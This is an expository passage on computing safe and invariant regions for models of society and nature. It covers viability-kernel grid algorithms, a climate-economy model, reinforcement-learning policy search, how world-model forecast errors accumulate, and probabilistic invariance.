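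Even a well-run stage reveals only the responses that occur at its scale and within its duration. A route-finding service used by one driver in a hundred can shorten those drivers' journeys without noticeably affecting traffic, but if everyone uses it, the recommended side streets fill up. Similarly, a trial in one town can't show what employers would do if the whole country had the system. An opponent may also behave well until the trial ends. Slow responses, such as growing dependence on the AI, may appear only several stages later. If a response takes ten years to develop and each stage lasts two, the operators will have expanded the system five times by the time the first stage's full effect is visible. Longer stages would reduce this problem if the rest of society changed slowly enough for the results still to apply.

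## Computing the region in small models of society and nature

Once someone has specified the variables, the dynamics, the bounds and people's responses, rightly or wrongly, finding the safe region is a computing problem. Researchers have solved it for several small models that combine nature and society.

### Deleting points from a grid

Algebra gave the region for the one-number system, but for most models a computer has to carry out the repeated removal of states on a grid. The standard algorithm is one that Patrick Saint-Pierre published in 1994. Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, use it to approximate the viability kernel:

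1. Lay a grid over the safe set, so that every safe state is within a small distance h of a grid point.
2. For each grid point and each action, compute where the system would be after a short time.
3. Treat the system as able to reach every grid point within a tolerance of that place. The tolerance is h plus an allowance for the error of approximating a curved path by a straight one.
4. Delete every point from which no action reaches a remaining point.
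5. Repeat step 4 until a round deletes nothing.

The procedure must stop, because the grid has finitely many points. Saint-Pierre proved that the result approaches the true viability kernel as the grid spacing and the time step shrink together in the right way.

The region computed on a finite grid can be too large. In the unrest example without disturbances, x' = 1.1x + u, the true kernel is |x| ≤ 3. A grid with spacing 0.1 has 101 points between −5 and 5, and the tolerance is 0.05. From x = 5, the strongest push leads to 5.2, which is too far from any grid point, so the first round deletes x = 5. It also deletes 4.9. After thirteen rounds the highest remaining point is 3.5, and the fourteenth round deletes nothing.

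The algorithm therefore classifies a country at 3.5 as safe. A full push takes that country to 3.55, which counts as 3.5 within the tolerance, but in reality unrest keeps rising and the country leaves the safe set at the fifteenth step. The computed edge is at 3 + 10h, where h is the tolerance, so the error is ten times the tolerance. A spacing of 0.01 puts the edge at 3.05. With a spacing of 1, the algorithm deletes nothing from the safe set.

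Kittel and colleagues warn that the approximation generally includes points outside the true kernel. A safety guarantee should instead err by excluding points. An analyst can do this by reversing the tolerance, keeping a point only if some action leads to a point at least 0.05 inside the remaining region. This puts the edge at 2.5, making the region smaller than necessary but invariant. Anyone assessing a claimed region should find out which version produced it.

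### Safe unaided or safe only under management

A viability kernel doesn't distinguish a society that stays acceptable by itself from one that would fail as soon as its controllers stopped work. If an AI is the controller, the difference matters a great deal. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, draw it by singling out the default dynamics, meaning what the system does when nobody intervenes. Every other action counts as management. They then sort states by what management can achieve from them, and name the regions after parts of a river:

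| Region | Acceptable now? | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes | Stays acceptable for ever without management |
| Glade | Yes | Management can reach a shelter without leaving the safe set |
| Lake | Yes | Management can stay in the safe set for ever, or reach a shelter by passing through unacceptable states |
| Backwater | Yes | Management can stay in the safe set for ever but can't reach a shelter |
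| Eddy | Sometimes | Management can return to the safe set again and again but can't stay there |
| Abyss | Sometimes | The system can return to the safe set only a limited number of times |
| Trench | No | The system can never return |

Shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters together make up the viability kernel, apart from some differences at the edges. The table omits states from which the system can reach the kernel only by passing through unacceptable conditions.

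In a lake, people must choose between keeping conditions acceptable throughout and eventually reaching a state that is safe without management. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a rapid move to a carbon-free economy could pose this choice if it temporarily made poorer countries worse off. Their example of a backwater is a "machine world" in which people control nature down to the smallest detail and have changed ecosystems so much that they cannot reach a shelter. Such a world could stay acceptable for ever, but only if the controls kept working.

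Small differences in the definitions can matter. In the unrest example without disturbances, a system at x = 0 stays there without management, but any small push away from it grows. Heitzig and colleagues require a shelter to withstand sufficiently small pushes, so this system has no shelter and every state with |x| < 3 is a backwater. Kittel and colleagues drop the requirement, which makes x = 0 a shelter and the other states in that range glades. They say that the difference is usually irrelevant in computed models, but in this one it determines whether the government can ever stop managing unrest. The stricter definition gives the right answer because real countries are subject to disturbances.

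The resulting regions depend just as much on the choice of safe set. Heitzig and colleagues apply their scheme to a model that divides a fixed stock of carbon between land, sea and air. Management halves the rate at which people take carbon from the land. With the limits they chose, the model has a shelter, a glade and some acceptable states that will leave the safe set for a time, but no lake or backwater. If they had set the minimum for carbon on land above the level at which the unmanaged system settles, there would be no shelter. They say they chose their parameter values "quite arbitrarily", and they picked their examples for simplicity rather than realism.

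### A three-variable model of climate and economy

Heitzig's group could analyse its two-variable models without an algorithm. Kittel and colleagues automated the work and tried it on a model with three variables. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes. Y is yearly world output in dollars. S, which here is not the safe set, is the stock of knowledge about renewable energy, measured by past production. With time in years, the equations are

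dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (0.03 − 0.0000857A)Y

dS/dt = R − S/50.

E stands for carbon emissions and R for renewable energy production. Energy demand is proportional to output, and fossil fuels supply a share 1/(1 + (S/σ)²) of it, where σ is the level of knowledge S at which renewables cost the same as fossil fuels. Output would grow by 3% a year without climate damage, and growth stops when A reaches 350.

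The safe set requires A to be at most 345 and output to be at least $40 trillion, its level in 2000. Management can halve the basic growth rate to 1.5%, or halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels. The model has no disturbances, so the result is a viability kernel rather than a robustly invariant region.

Two adjustments make the model fit on a grid. The first maps each variable's infinite range to the interval from 0 to 1, with its present value in the middle. The second rescales time so that the system moves at nearly the same speed everywhere. Rescaling time doesn't change the regions, because they depend on whether the system can reach a state, not when. For the same reason, the regions don't show how many years a recovery would take.

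The model has a shelter where knowledge is high enough for renewables to displace fossil fuels without further help. The glade is only a thin layer beneath it. In the backwater, renewables can't become competitive even with full support, but slower growth can keep carbon within its limit. With growth moderated to 2.7%, for example, the model settles at A = 315 with output of $43.5 trillion. This satisfies both limits, but output is more than a third below the $70 trillion that Kittel and colleagues take as the present level, and it stops growing.

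They put the present state, roughly that of 2015, at A = 240 and S = 5 × 10¹¹ gigajoules. The figure for S is especially rough, because they halved an estimate of all past renewable energy use to allow for forgotten knowledge, then halved it again to be cautious. Without management, the modelled world passes the carbon limit in a little over twenty years.

The algorithm places this state between the shelter and the backwater, in a time-limited lake. Humanity could support renewables, exceed the carbon limit for a while and end in the shelter, or it could slow growth, stay within both limits and need management forever. The lake is time-limited because the system can't remain in it, so the choice has a deadline. A single forecast would not have revealed this because it follows only one course of action, while the classification covers all those the model allows.

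But the classification depends on the grid. One error is visible when Kittel and colleagues vary the growth rate available under management. The equations imply that the backwater disappears when this rate reaches about 2.95%, because carbon then settles above its limit, but on the grid it disappears at about 2.8%. The backwater is what remains of the kernel after removing every state that can reach a shelter, so an error in either the kernel or the set of removed states can distort it.

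The reported sizes are shares of grid points, not probabilities of being in each region. They depend on the squeezed scale, in which half of each axis covers values below the present one. A different midpoint would change the shares without changing the model.

### What each extra variable costs

With 100 grid points per variable, a model with two variables needs 10,000 points, one with three needs a million, and one with ten needs 10²⁰. At a billion points per second, a single round of deletions for ten variables would take about 3,200 years. Storing one bit per point would take 12.5 million terabytes. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only one more variable in the same time.

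A coarser grid would not solve the problem. With eleven points per variable, the ten-variable grid would have a manageable 26 billion points, but in the unrest example the computation deleted no points from the eleven-point grid.

Other algorithms can be more efficient on particular problems, but Kittel and colleagues note that they converge to the true kernel only under stricter conditions. One extension trains a classifier on the kept and deleted points, then replaces the huge list of points with the learned boundary. This makes the region easier to store and use, but the boundary can be wrong in the gaps between the training points.

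### Counting the states that survive

It is much cheaper to estimate how large a region is than to find its shape. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, define survivability as the share of the safe set from which a system stays safe for a time t when nobody steers it:

survivability(t) = volume of states that stay safe until t / volume of the safe set.

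In the unrest example without control or disturbances, this is 1/1.1ᵗ, which is 62% after five steps, 39% after ten, and approaches zero over time.

The estimate comes from simulating randomly chosen starting states and counting how many survive. If a share p of N samples survives, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is below 3 percentage points with 300 samples. This error does not depend on the number of variables, so a larger model needs no more samples for the same precision, although each simulation takes longer.

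Hellmann and colleagues used this to study power networks far too large for the grid algorithm. Their model of the Scandinavian network has 236 nodes, each with a phase and a frequency, for a total of 472 variables. They disturbed each node 300 times, one node at a time, and checked whether any frequency left its permitted range within about 18 seconds. A few nodes were especially vulnerable, as they were in a British network of 120 nodes. Survivability did not correlate significantly with basin stability, the share of starting states from which a system eventually settles down. A power network may eventually return to normal even after a swing large enough to trip its generators.

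The same distinction appeared in a two-variable carbon model. As people took more carbon from the land, survivability fell almost steadily. Basin stability stayed at its maximum until the model acquired a second possible end state, so it did not reflect the growing number of paths that passed through near-desert conditions before recovering.

Hellmann and colleagues point out that sampling can't find a viability kernel in the same way, because whether a state belongs to the kernel depends on the best control, which may be unknown. An analyst can instead fix a policy and sample the system under it. Every state that survives forever under that policy is in the kernel, so the share of states that survive is a lower limit on the kernel's share of the safe set. But simulations can miss failures that happen after they end. Sampling can also miss rare failures. If all 300 sampled states survive,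 up to about 1% of starting states could still fail, at 95% confidence.

### Letting an agent search for a policy

The remaining difficulty is finding a good policy. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues gave this task to a learning agent in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019). They used the three-variable model and a larger one whose seven variables are land carbon, atmospheric carbon, underground carbon, temperature, population, capital and renewable energy knowledge. In the larger model, the agent could tax carbon, subsidise renewables, protect nature or combine these measures. It had to keep atmospheric carbon below the same limit as before and consumption above $7,850 per person per year.

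The agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step it moves its estimate towards

reward now + γ × highest estimated value in the next state,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. A table with one entry for every state and action would eventually give the best values, but the table becomes unmanageable for the same reason as the grid. Strnad and colleagues replaced it with a neural network, which estimates values for states it has never visited.

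The agent found policies that led into the safe set in both models, including some new ones. The timing of carbon taxes and renewable subsidies was crucial. The agent also scales better than a grid, which would need 10¹⁴ points to cover the seven-variable model at a hundred points per variable.

However, the method loses the proof of convergence. The agent may fail to find a safe policy that exists, and its estimated values can be wrong in states it rarely visits. Discounting also makes the objective different from staying safe forever, because with γ = 0.99, a failure 500 steps ahead carries less than 1% of the weight of a failure now.

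A policy that the agent finds can still prove that a starting state is viable. Both models are deterministic, so anyone can replay the policy from that state and check each step. If the path stays in the safe set and ends in a verified shelter, the starting state is viable forever within the model. If the agent finds no such path, the state may or may not be viable.

The two methods disagree about the present state. The grid algorithm placed it in a lake, but Kittel and colleagues report that the learning agent's results suggest a glade, from which the world could reach the shelter without exceeding the carbon limit. They say that their grid algorithm tends to underestimate the set of states that can reach a target, so it may have missed a path. The available actions may also differ, because their formal list applies one measure at a time, with rapid switching, while Strnad and colleagues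 allow combinations. An accurate replay of the agent's path would show whether the present state is in a glade, at least for the actions the agent used.

### Comparing the small model with the world

Researchers can compute regions for models with a few variables, and these regions show deadlines and dependence on management. The computations take the equations as given, so they don't test whether the real system follows them. Kittel and colleagues present theirs as a stylised example, and it isn't a forecast, but ten years of further data show how an assessor could check such a model.

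From the 2015 starting point, the model's carbon equation adds about 5 billion tonnes of carbon a year to the atmosphere, or 2.4 parts per million, which is close to the observed rise. With A = 240, its output equation gives growth of 0.9% a year, far below the actual growth in world output, which has averaged well over 2% a year since 2015, even with the pandemic.

Halving the climate damage reduces the gap by raising the model's growth to about 2%. But even under the low-growth policy, carbon then settles at 350, just above the limit, and the backwater disappears. Another way to reduce the gap is to leave the damage unchanged and raise basic growth to 5%, which brings the model's growth to 2.9%. If management can still halve the basic rate, the economy can settle at A = 292 with output of $40.3 trillion, just inside both limits, and the backwater survives. Both changes bring the model closer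 to the same data, but the region survives only with the second.

The mismatch may also come from the model's assumption that the climate warms as soon as carbon rises, which makes the damage arrive too early. Correcting this would require adding temperature as a fourth variable, which would make the grid a hundred times larger.

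## Accepting approximate invariance: how model error adds up

The climate model got the world economy's growth rate badly wrong, and any model of society will be wrong somewhere. A region that is invariant in the model may therefore not be invariant in reality. A weaker claim may still hold, that the state never strays more than a stated distance outside the region. This is approximate invariance. For a region R and a distance δ it requires that

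a system that starts in R never goes further than δ outside R.

If R lies at least δ inside the safe set, a system that starts in R never leaves the safe set, which is all that safety requires. This still depends on an invariant region, because the system never leaves the set of states it can reach from R. In practice, though, an analyst can work with a region that is slightly wrong, provided she can say by how much.

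### Tying the distance to the disturbance

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, describe how small sensing errors could take cars over the edges of narrow lanes, and how delays caused collisions between flying robots. The usual remedy was to leave a buffer, but engineers had no good way to calculate its size. Input-to-state safety gives them one by tying the distance to the largest disturbance, d. In its simplest form it requires

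distance outside R ≤ γ(d),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ(d) increases with d. Because "input" usually means the controller's action, *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) argues for calling this disturbance-to-state safety instead.

Kolathaya and Ames give an example in continuous time, dx/dt = −x + x²u, with x ≤ 2 as the safe set. With u = 0, the system stays safe because any positive x shrinks. But if a disturbance of 1 is added to u when x = 2, x grows without limit. Under the control rule u = −x², their theorem guarantees that a disturbance of size d keeps x below 2 + d²/4, or 2.25 for d = 1. This bound is conservative, since x can't rise past 2 under this rule unless the disturbance exceeds 4.5. The rule works well because it sets u to −4 at x = 2, and the example puts no limit on the size of u.

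The government in the unrest example can push by at most 0.3. If it always cancels as much unrest as it can, unrest that starts within d stays within d, as long as d is no more than the earlier limit of 3/11. For disturbances d above 0.1, a country that starts within 0.1 therefore goes at most d − 0.1 outside the region |x| ≤ 0.1. The largest invariant region, |x| ≤ 2, has no such tolerance. If the disturbance is 0.12 rather than 0.1, a country that starts at 2 leaves the safe set at the thirtieth step. An analyst who wants approximate invariance should therefore keep society well inside the largest region.

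### How one-step errors grow

A model's mistakes act like an extra disturbance. If the unrest model is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and the government observes unrest before every action, the disturbance bound rises from 0.1 to 0.11 and the region shrinks from 2 to 1.9. The mistakes do more damage when a check relies on predictions many steps ahead without new observations, because each prediction starts from the previous one.

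Let L be the expansion factor, the most by which one step can multiply the gap between two states that receive the same actions and disturbances. Let e be the model's largest error over one step. If E_k is the gap between the predicted and real states after k steps, the next gap consists of the old one, multiplied by at most L, and a new error of at most e:

E_{k+1} ≤ L·E_k + e.

If the forecast starts from the true state, the gap is at most e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. Adding up the series gives

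E_N ≤ e(Lᴺ − 1)/(L − 1),

or Ne when L = 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a bound of this kind to work by Asadi and colleagues in 2018. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a short proof, which requires the limit on e to hold for every state and action that the two paths visit.

Suppose that a forecast is useful as long as it is within 0.5 of the truth, perhaps because the predicted path stays at least 0.5 inside the safe set. The bound then guarantees the following numbers of steps:

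| Expansion factor L | e = 0.01 | e = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18 | 25 |
| 1.05 | 25 | 36 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.9 | No limit (error at most 0.1) | No limit (error at most 0.05) |

At L = 1.1, doubling the model's accuracy adds only seven steps. Reaching 50 steps would require a one-step error of about 0.0004, some 23 times smaller than 0.01. When L is below 1, the system contracts, so each step shrinks old errors and the total error levels off at e/(1 − L). If the predicted path stays inside R for ever, the real path then stays within e/(1 − L) of R for ever. A check of one-step accuracy can therefore support approximate invariance indefinitely, but only if the system contracts and the limit on e keeps holding.

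Predicting the distant state without the steps in between avoids feeding errors back into the model. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) proposes this for tasks such as handling objects, where L is usually above 1, but concedes that it moves the difficulty elsewhere. For society, the new difficulty would be a shortage of data. A model that predicts ten years ahead in one step has to learn from ten-year periods, and a century of records contains only ten that don't overlap.

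### Which social processes contract

Nobody seems to have measured an expansion factor for society as a whole, but reasonable guesses are possible for parts of it. Some public moods and attitudes probably contract. In the forecasting tournaments of 2020, many series returned towards their old levels after the pandemic's first shock, as a contracting process would, but this is evidence from only one shock.

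Public debt can contract or expand forecast errors, depending on interest and growth rates. Measured as a share of GDP, an existing debt is multiplied each year by (1 + interest rate)/(1 + growth rate), so its expansion factor is about 0.98 when interest is 3% and growth is 5%, and about 1.02 when the rates are reversed. Suppose a forecaster underestimates the yearly deficit by 1% of GDP. After twenty years the debt forecast is too low by about 17% of GDP in the first case and 24% in the second. After a century the errors are about 45% and 301% of GDP. The benefit of slow contraction is therefore small over one government's term but large for a guarantee meant to last.

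Early in an epidemic, if each case causes two more, an error in the case count doubles with every round of infection. Errors begin to shrink once immunity or caution means each case causes fewer than one more on average. Bank runs and arms races also have periods when small differences grow, and a safety check matters most during such periods.

A government can create contraction by responding to what it sees. In the unrest example, suppose it always pushes against unrest with a force of 0.2|x|, which it can do as long as |x| is at most 1.5. The rule becomes

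x' = 1.1x − 0.2x + w = 0.9x + w.

With a one-step model error of 0.01, the forecast is now never wrong by more than 0.1 for a given sequence of disturbances, and unrest that starts within 1.1 stays there. But the factor returns to 1.1 if the government stops responding or is already responding as strongly as it can, so the forecast becomes least reliable in a crisis.

Errors that would each shrink on their own can grow when they feed into each other. Suppose that errors about unrest and errors about unemployment would each shrink by 5% per step on their own, but each also adds a tenth of its size to the other. If both are off by 1, at the next step both are off by 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05. An analyst who studied the two separately would miss this growth.

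Contraction also doesn't show that conditions are acceptable. A poor and violent society may return to poverty and violence after every attempt at reform, and forecasts of it may be very accurate. An analyst must show separately that the path the system settles on is safe.

### Errors in learned world models

The world model for a society would probably be at least partly learned from data, as many robots' world models are, so research on those models gives some idea of what to expect. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026) measured expansion as the ratio of the distance between two states after twenty predicted steps to the distance before, and reported the 95th percentile across pairs. For a model of videos of moving digits, this figure averaged 4.96. Training the model to make its longer forecasts agree with later observations reduced the average to 1.01, with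 four of six runs below 1, and halved the forecast error.

The same training never brought the average ratio below 1 for a simulated pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart or videos of real people. For the pendulum it fell from 2.51 to 1.74. A ratio of 1.74 means only about 3% growth per step, but that would multiply an error by about 16 over a hundred steps. The pendulum and the cart are closer to governing a society than the other cases are, because their models have to predict the results of actions. Adding random noise to the digits during training increased the expansion. Bhand and Joshi ran small experiments and don't present their ratio as a proven limit.

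A learned model can contract even when the real system does not. Suppose that, without intervention, unrest grows by 10% per step, but the model predicts that it falls by 10%. At unrest level x, the model's one-step error is 0.2x, which is only 0.01 when x = 0.05. An analyst who tests the model at that level, and sees that it multiplies unrest by 0.9 each step, would conclude that its forecasts can't be off by more than 0.1. But the gap exceeds 0.5 at the twenty-fifth step, because unrest has risen to levels where the one-step error is much larger. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) warns that the constants in its version of the bound apply only to the forecasts considered and are not measured properties of its models as a whole.

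Training a model to contract can also remove information it needs. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, built a toy system with one quantity to remember and two sources of irrelevant noise. Shrinking all three by 22% per step suppressed the noise but raised the error in the remembered quantity from 0.108 to 0.574, while shrinking only the noise kept the error at 0.108. A model of unrest that shrank every difference between countries at each step would soon lose the difference between a trusting country and a distrustful one.

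In a network, an error about one person or organisation can spread to its neighbours. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied this in simulated networks of 50 nodes. When a model must also predict how the links change, errors about nodes cause errors about links, which cause more errors about nodes. Song and Cai prove that the two kinds of error can then grow faster together than either would alone, as unrest and unemployment did above.

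Their experiments also show how poorly a worst-case factor can predict actual error growth. For nodes arranged in a chain, they estimated an average factor of 8.7, which would allow an error to grow about 10³⁰-fold over 32 steps, but the measured errors stayed tiny. Networks in which every node was linked to every other had by far the highest factor, about 225, yet none of their three runs diverged. All three runs diverged for networks with a few highly connected hubs, whose factor was only about 24. Many online social networks also have such hubs, but this result may not apply to them, because Song and Cai's nodes stand for things like software agents and tools, and three runs per network shape is very few. If the factor is above 1, an assessor can't use the bound to guarantee a long forecast, but the forecast may still be accurate.

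An AI that plans with a learned model makes the model's errors worse in another way. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model is wrong by 0.01 about 99 policies and by 0.3, in the optimistic direction, about one. Its average error is about 0.013, but an AI searching for the policy predicted to be safest may well choose the one the model gets most wrong. The limit e therefore has to hold for every policy the AI might choose, and average accuracy on past policies can't establish that.

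### Deciding when a forecast expires

If forecasts go bad at a known rate, an operator can calculate when to look again. Delgrange suggests that error bounds, updated as data arrive, should determine how far ahead an agent plans. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, tests a related idea. His main theorem concerns how a model's error can differ between situations related by a symmetry, such as a scene and its mirror image, but the differences grow by the same arithmetic as above and follow three laws:

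- In an expanding direction, the length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of the initial accuracy. At L = 1.1, starting ten times closer to the truth buys about 24 more steps.
- In a neutral direction, where L = 1, recurring errors add up in proportion to time.
- In a contracting direction, they level off above zero.

If the real system conserves a quantity exactly and the model conserves it to within η per step, the error in that quantity is at most Tη after T steps, even if the rest of the system is chaotic. This helps explain why astronomers can predict eclipses millennia ahead, while forecasters can predict the weather only about two weeks ahead.

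Wang's most relevant experiment used a standard chaotic test system in which 40 variables sit in a ring and each affects its neighbours. An agent forecast the system and could observe its true state only a fixed number of times. Wang compared two observation schedules, each based on the growth rates of a different learned model. One model had the ring's symmetry built in, so it treated all 40 positions alike, and it recovered the system's growth rates well. The other model, which lacked this symmetry, predicted single steps about as accurately but overestimated the fastest growth rate by a factor of roughly 3.4. As a result, its schedule placed observations far too close together, and they ran out early, leaving the rest of the run unobserved.

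The same model made the forecasts under both schedules, so only the timing differed. With the accurate growth rate, the forecast error exceeded the tolerance in a median of 10% of steps, compared with 63% with the inflated rate. The schedule based on the accurate rate did better in all 20 repetitions. Overestimating the growth rate would be cautious if observations were unlimited, but censuses and inspections cost money, and Wang proves that overestimating the rate by some factor raises the number of observations needed by the same factor.

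This small-scale, single-author preprint shows that the method requires fewer observations, but not that it improves safety. A separate test of whether the certified horizon prevents entry into an unsafe region was inconclusive. The method also did much worse on other people's models. When Wang applied it to 84 publicly available models for simulated robot control, it produced no horizon for half of them, and for the rest the measured horizon was typically half the certified one or less. The growth rate is also of little use if the error is too large at the start. For a larger model from Meta, the growth rate alone implied a horizon of about nine steps, but on recordings of real robots the error was already above the threshold after one step.

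The successful half of the experiment would be hard to repeat for a society. It relied on a symmetry that the real system obeys exactly, and countries aren't interchangeable the way positions on a ring are. Wang shows that collecting calibration data and correcting the inflated rate closes most of the gap, so an analyst without a symmetry could compare past forecasts with outcomes instead. This would require enough past forecasts made under similar conditions, and the dynamics would have to stay the same.

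### What renewal resets

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) includes returning to observed evidence at intervals among the remedies for growing forecast errors. Renewing a certificate does this, since it begins with fresh measurements. But measurements have errors too. *SJEPA* (2026) gives the bound for a forecast that starts with an error E₀:

E_N ≤ Lᴺ·E₀ + e(Lᴺ − 1)/(L − 1).

With L = 1.1 and e = 0.01, a measurement error of 0.1 reduces the useful forecast from 18 steps to 11. Halving the measurement error would extend it to 14 steps, while halving the model's error instead would extend it to 13. If the figures take three steps to compile, only eight steps of useful forecast remain when they arrive.

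An analyst who renews the certificate by measuring unrest every eleven steps, without delay, can keep her forecast within 0.5 of the truth indefinitely, as long as the limits on L, e and the measurement error hold. But measuring unrest doesn't reduce it. If unrest has drifted from 1 to 1.9 since the last certificate, the new measurement corrects her estimate, but unrest is still 1.9.

Approximate invariance can do harm if each renewal of a certificate starts from wherever the last one ended. Suppose a certificate allows society to stray 2% beyond the region's edge, and the next certificate starts from the widened region. After n renewals the edge has moved out by a factor of 1.02ⁿ, which about doubles the region's extent after 35 renewals.

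In the unrest example, suppose the first certificate uses a cautious edge of 1 and each renewal widens it by 2%. The region stays invariant against the worst disturbance through the thirty-fifth renewal, so each certificate up to then could be correct in its own terms. The thirty-sixth renewal moves the edge from just under 2 to 2.04, beyond the largest region that the government can hold. An assessor who compared this renewal only with the previous one would see nothing unusual, because both widened the edge by the same percentage.

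Something similar has happened in fisheries science without any certificates. In 1995 Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline", in which each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so losses that would have looked enormous against the original stocks looked modest to them.

Measuring every renewal against the original boundary prevents this. A country that has strayed 2% outside then fails its renewal and has to come back before it can be certified again. Measurement errors don't accumulate across renewals either. If readings can be wrong by 0.1 and the edge is at 1, accepting only readings up to 0.9 ensures that the country is really inside, at the first renewal and at the hundredth. (If each certificate also carries a small chance of failure, those chances still add up, wherever the boundary is.)

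The boundary can't be fixed permanently, because scientists learn more and the dynamics change, as when a higher growth factor halved the region in the unrest example. An assessor should therefore ask for the reasons behind any change of boundary, and whether they would have been just as convincing if society had been in a different state. New evidence about the growth factor passes this test, but the fact that unrest now stands at 1.02 and nothing has gone wrong yet does not. If every earlier boundary is also kept on file, each renewal can include the total distance the boundary has moved from the first one as well as the latest change.

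## Accepting invariance with a probability

While approximate invariance allows the state to stray slightly outside the region, invariance with a probability allows it to leave altogether, as long as that is unlikely. Robust invariance may require rejecting a plan for society because of a one-in-a-billion disturbance, which few people would do.

### What the probability covers

Gao and colleagues define this kind of invariance for a fixed number of steps and for ever. A region R is invariant for N steps with probability p if

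for every x in R there is a policy under which the chance that x₁, x₂, …, x_N all lie in R is at least p.

The endless version requires the same of all later states. In both versions, p is the chance that the whole path stays inside the region. Requiring this chance to be high is stricter than requiring a high chance at each step. If a system has a 99% chance of being inside at each of 100 independent steps, its chance of being inside at all of them is only 37%.

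The definition also concerns the probability of staying in R rather than in the safe set. In the unrest example, suppose disturbances are random and spread evenly up to 0.1. A country at 2.5 that pushes at full force has a better than 99.99% chance of staying in the safe set forever, but only a 75% chance of being within 2.5 at the next step. So |x| ≤ 2.5 is a poor region by this definition. An assessor should check which of the two probabilities a claim refers to.

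Accepting a small risk makes the safe set considerably larger. Unrest that starts at x runs away only if the future disturbances, each divided by 1.1 once for every step until it arrives, add up to more than 3 − x. The chance of staying safe forever is therefore 100% if unrest starts at 2, about 99% at 2.7, 94% at 2.8, 50% at 3 and zero at 4.

Probability also allows for disturbances with no upper limit, which robust invariance can't handle. Gao and colleagues model a room whose temperature a heating and cooling system should keep between 23 and 28°C while normally distributed noise disturbs it every minute. They find that the whole range is invariant for 50 minutes with 98% probability. In 1,000 simulated runs that started at 23°C, the temperature fell below the range in about 1.5%.

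### Why "for ever" still needs an invariant region

The room will eventually leave its temperature range, because normally distributed noise occasionally produces a disturbance large enough to push the temperature out from anywhere in the range. If the chance of such a disturbance is at least q at each step, the chance of staying in the range for N steps is at most (1 − q)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows for any q > 0. With a controller that aimed for the middle of the range, the risk of leaving would usually be below one in a million each minute, but the room would still leave after about three years on average.

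Bounded disturbances can lead to the same result. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that a system has a positive chance of staying safe for ever from at least one starting state if and only if the safe set contains a robustly invariant region. If there is no such region, the chance is zero from every state. They make the following assumptions:

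- The safe set is closed and bounded, so it includes its own edge and no quantity in it can grow without limit.
- A fixed, continuous rule gives the next state from the present state and the disturbance. It has no separate control, but a fixed, continuous policy can be part of the rule.
- Disturbances are independent of one another and have the same probability distribution at every step.
- The set W of possible disturbances is closed and bounded, and the disturbances close to any member of W have a positive total probability.

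A system that starts in a robustly invariant region stays there, which proves one direction. For the other, let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x, and suppose that V is positive somewhere. By the first two assumptions, V attains its maximum, m, at some state. From that state, m is the average of V over the possible next states, counting unsafe ones as zero. None of these values exceeds m, so the next state must also have the value m with probability one.

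The system therefore moves from one highest-value state to another and, with probability one, never leaves the safe set, so m is 1. Let R be the set of all these states. If some disturbance in W could push the system out of R, then all sufficiently similar disturbances would too, because the rule is continuous and R includes its own edge. Together they have a positive probability, which contradicts the previous step. So no disturbance in W can do this, and R is robustly invariant.

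In the unrest example, no invariant region exists once disturbances can reach 0.28. If they are random and spread evenly up to that size, a government that cancels as much unrest as it can will usually keep it low. But 53 disturbances in a row above 0.276 in the same direction would push the country out of the safe set. The chance of such a run is about one in 10¹¹⁴, but the country has unlimited time for one to occur. The theorem doesn't specify when the exit happens, so the country can have zero chance of staying safe forever and still face negligible risk over any period that people care about.

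Gao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for systems with a controller. A set can be invariant for ever with positive probability p only if it contains a region where some policy can keep the system with probability one. From every other state in the set, some action must also keep the system in the set at the next step with probability at least p. They illustrate this with a robot that sometimes drifts sideways on a board with obstacles. From some starting positions, the robot can avoid the obstacles for ever with probability 90%, because there is one cell it never leaves once it enters. Their proof assumes that some state attains the highest probability of staying in the set for ever, which Wu and colleagues derive from their assumptions.

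Guaranteeing safety takes even stronger control when noise acts at every instant. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) considers a quantity x that tends to grow and must stay below 1. Without noise, a push of about 1 is enough at the boundary. With noise, the paper's condition for staying safe with probability one requires a push that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − x). As x approaches 1, this push grows without limit and exceeds what any government can exert.

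An analyst who is unsure which model is right can still assign a positive probability to endless safety. If all her candidate models meet the theorem's assumptions, that probability can't exceed her confidence that an invariant region exists, because endless safety has zero probability in every model without one. Anyone who claims that a plan is 90% likely to keep society safe forever, under fixed dynamics, must therefore be at least 90% confident that such a region exists.

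### What probability adds around a strict region

When an invariant region does exist, a guarantee that holds only with some probability can cover a much larger region. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a point in a disc of radius 1 tends to move halfway to the centre at each step, while a random disturbance moves it inwards or outwards. The disturbance is stronger further from the centre. Beyond a radius of about 0.32, the worst disturbance can move the point outwards, so the largest robustly invariant region covers only 10% of the disc. But that disturbance is about 14 standard deviations from the average, and their probabilistic method certifies about 87% of the disc.

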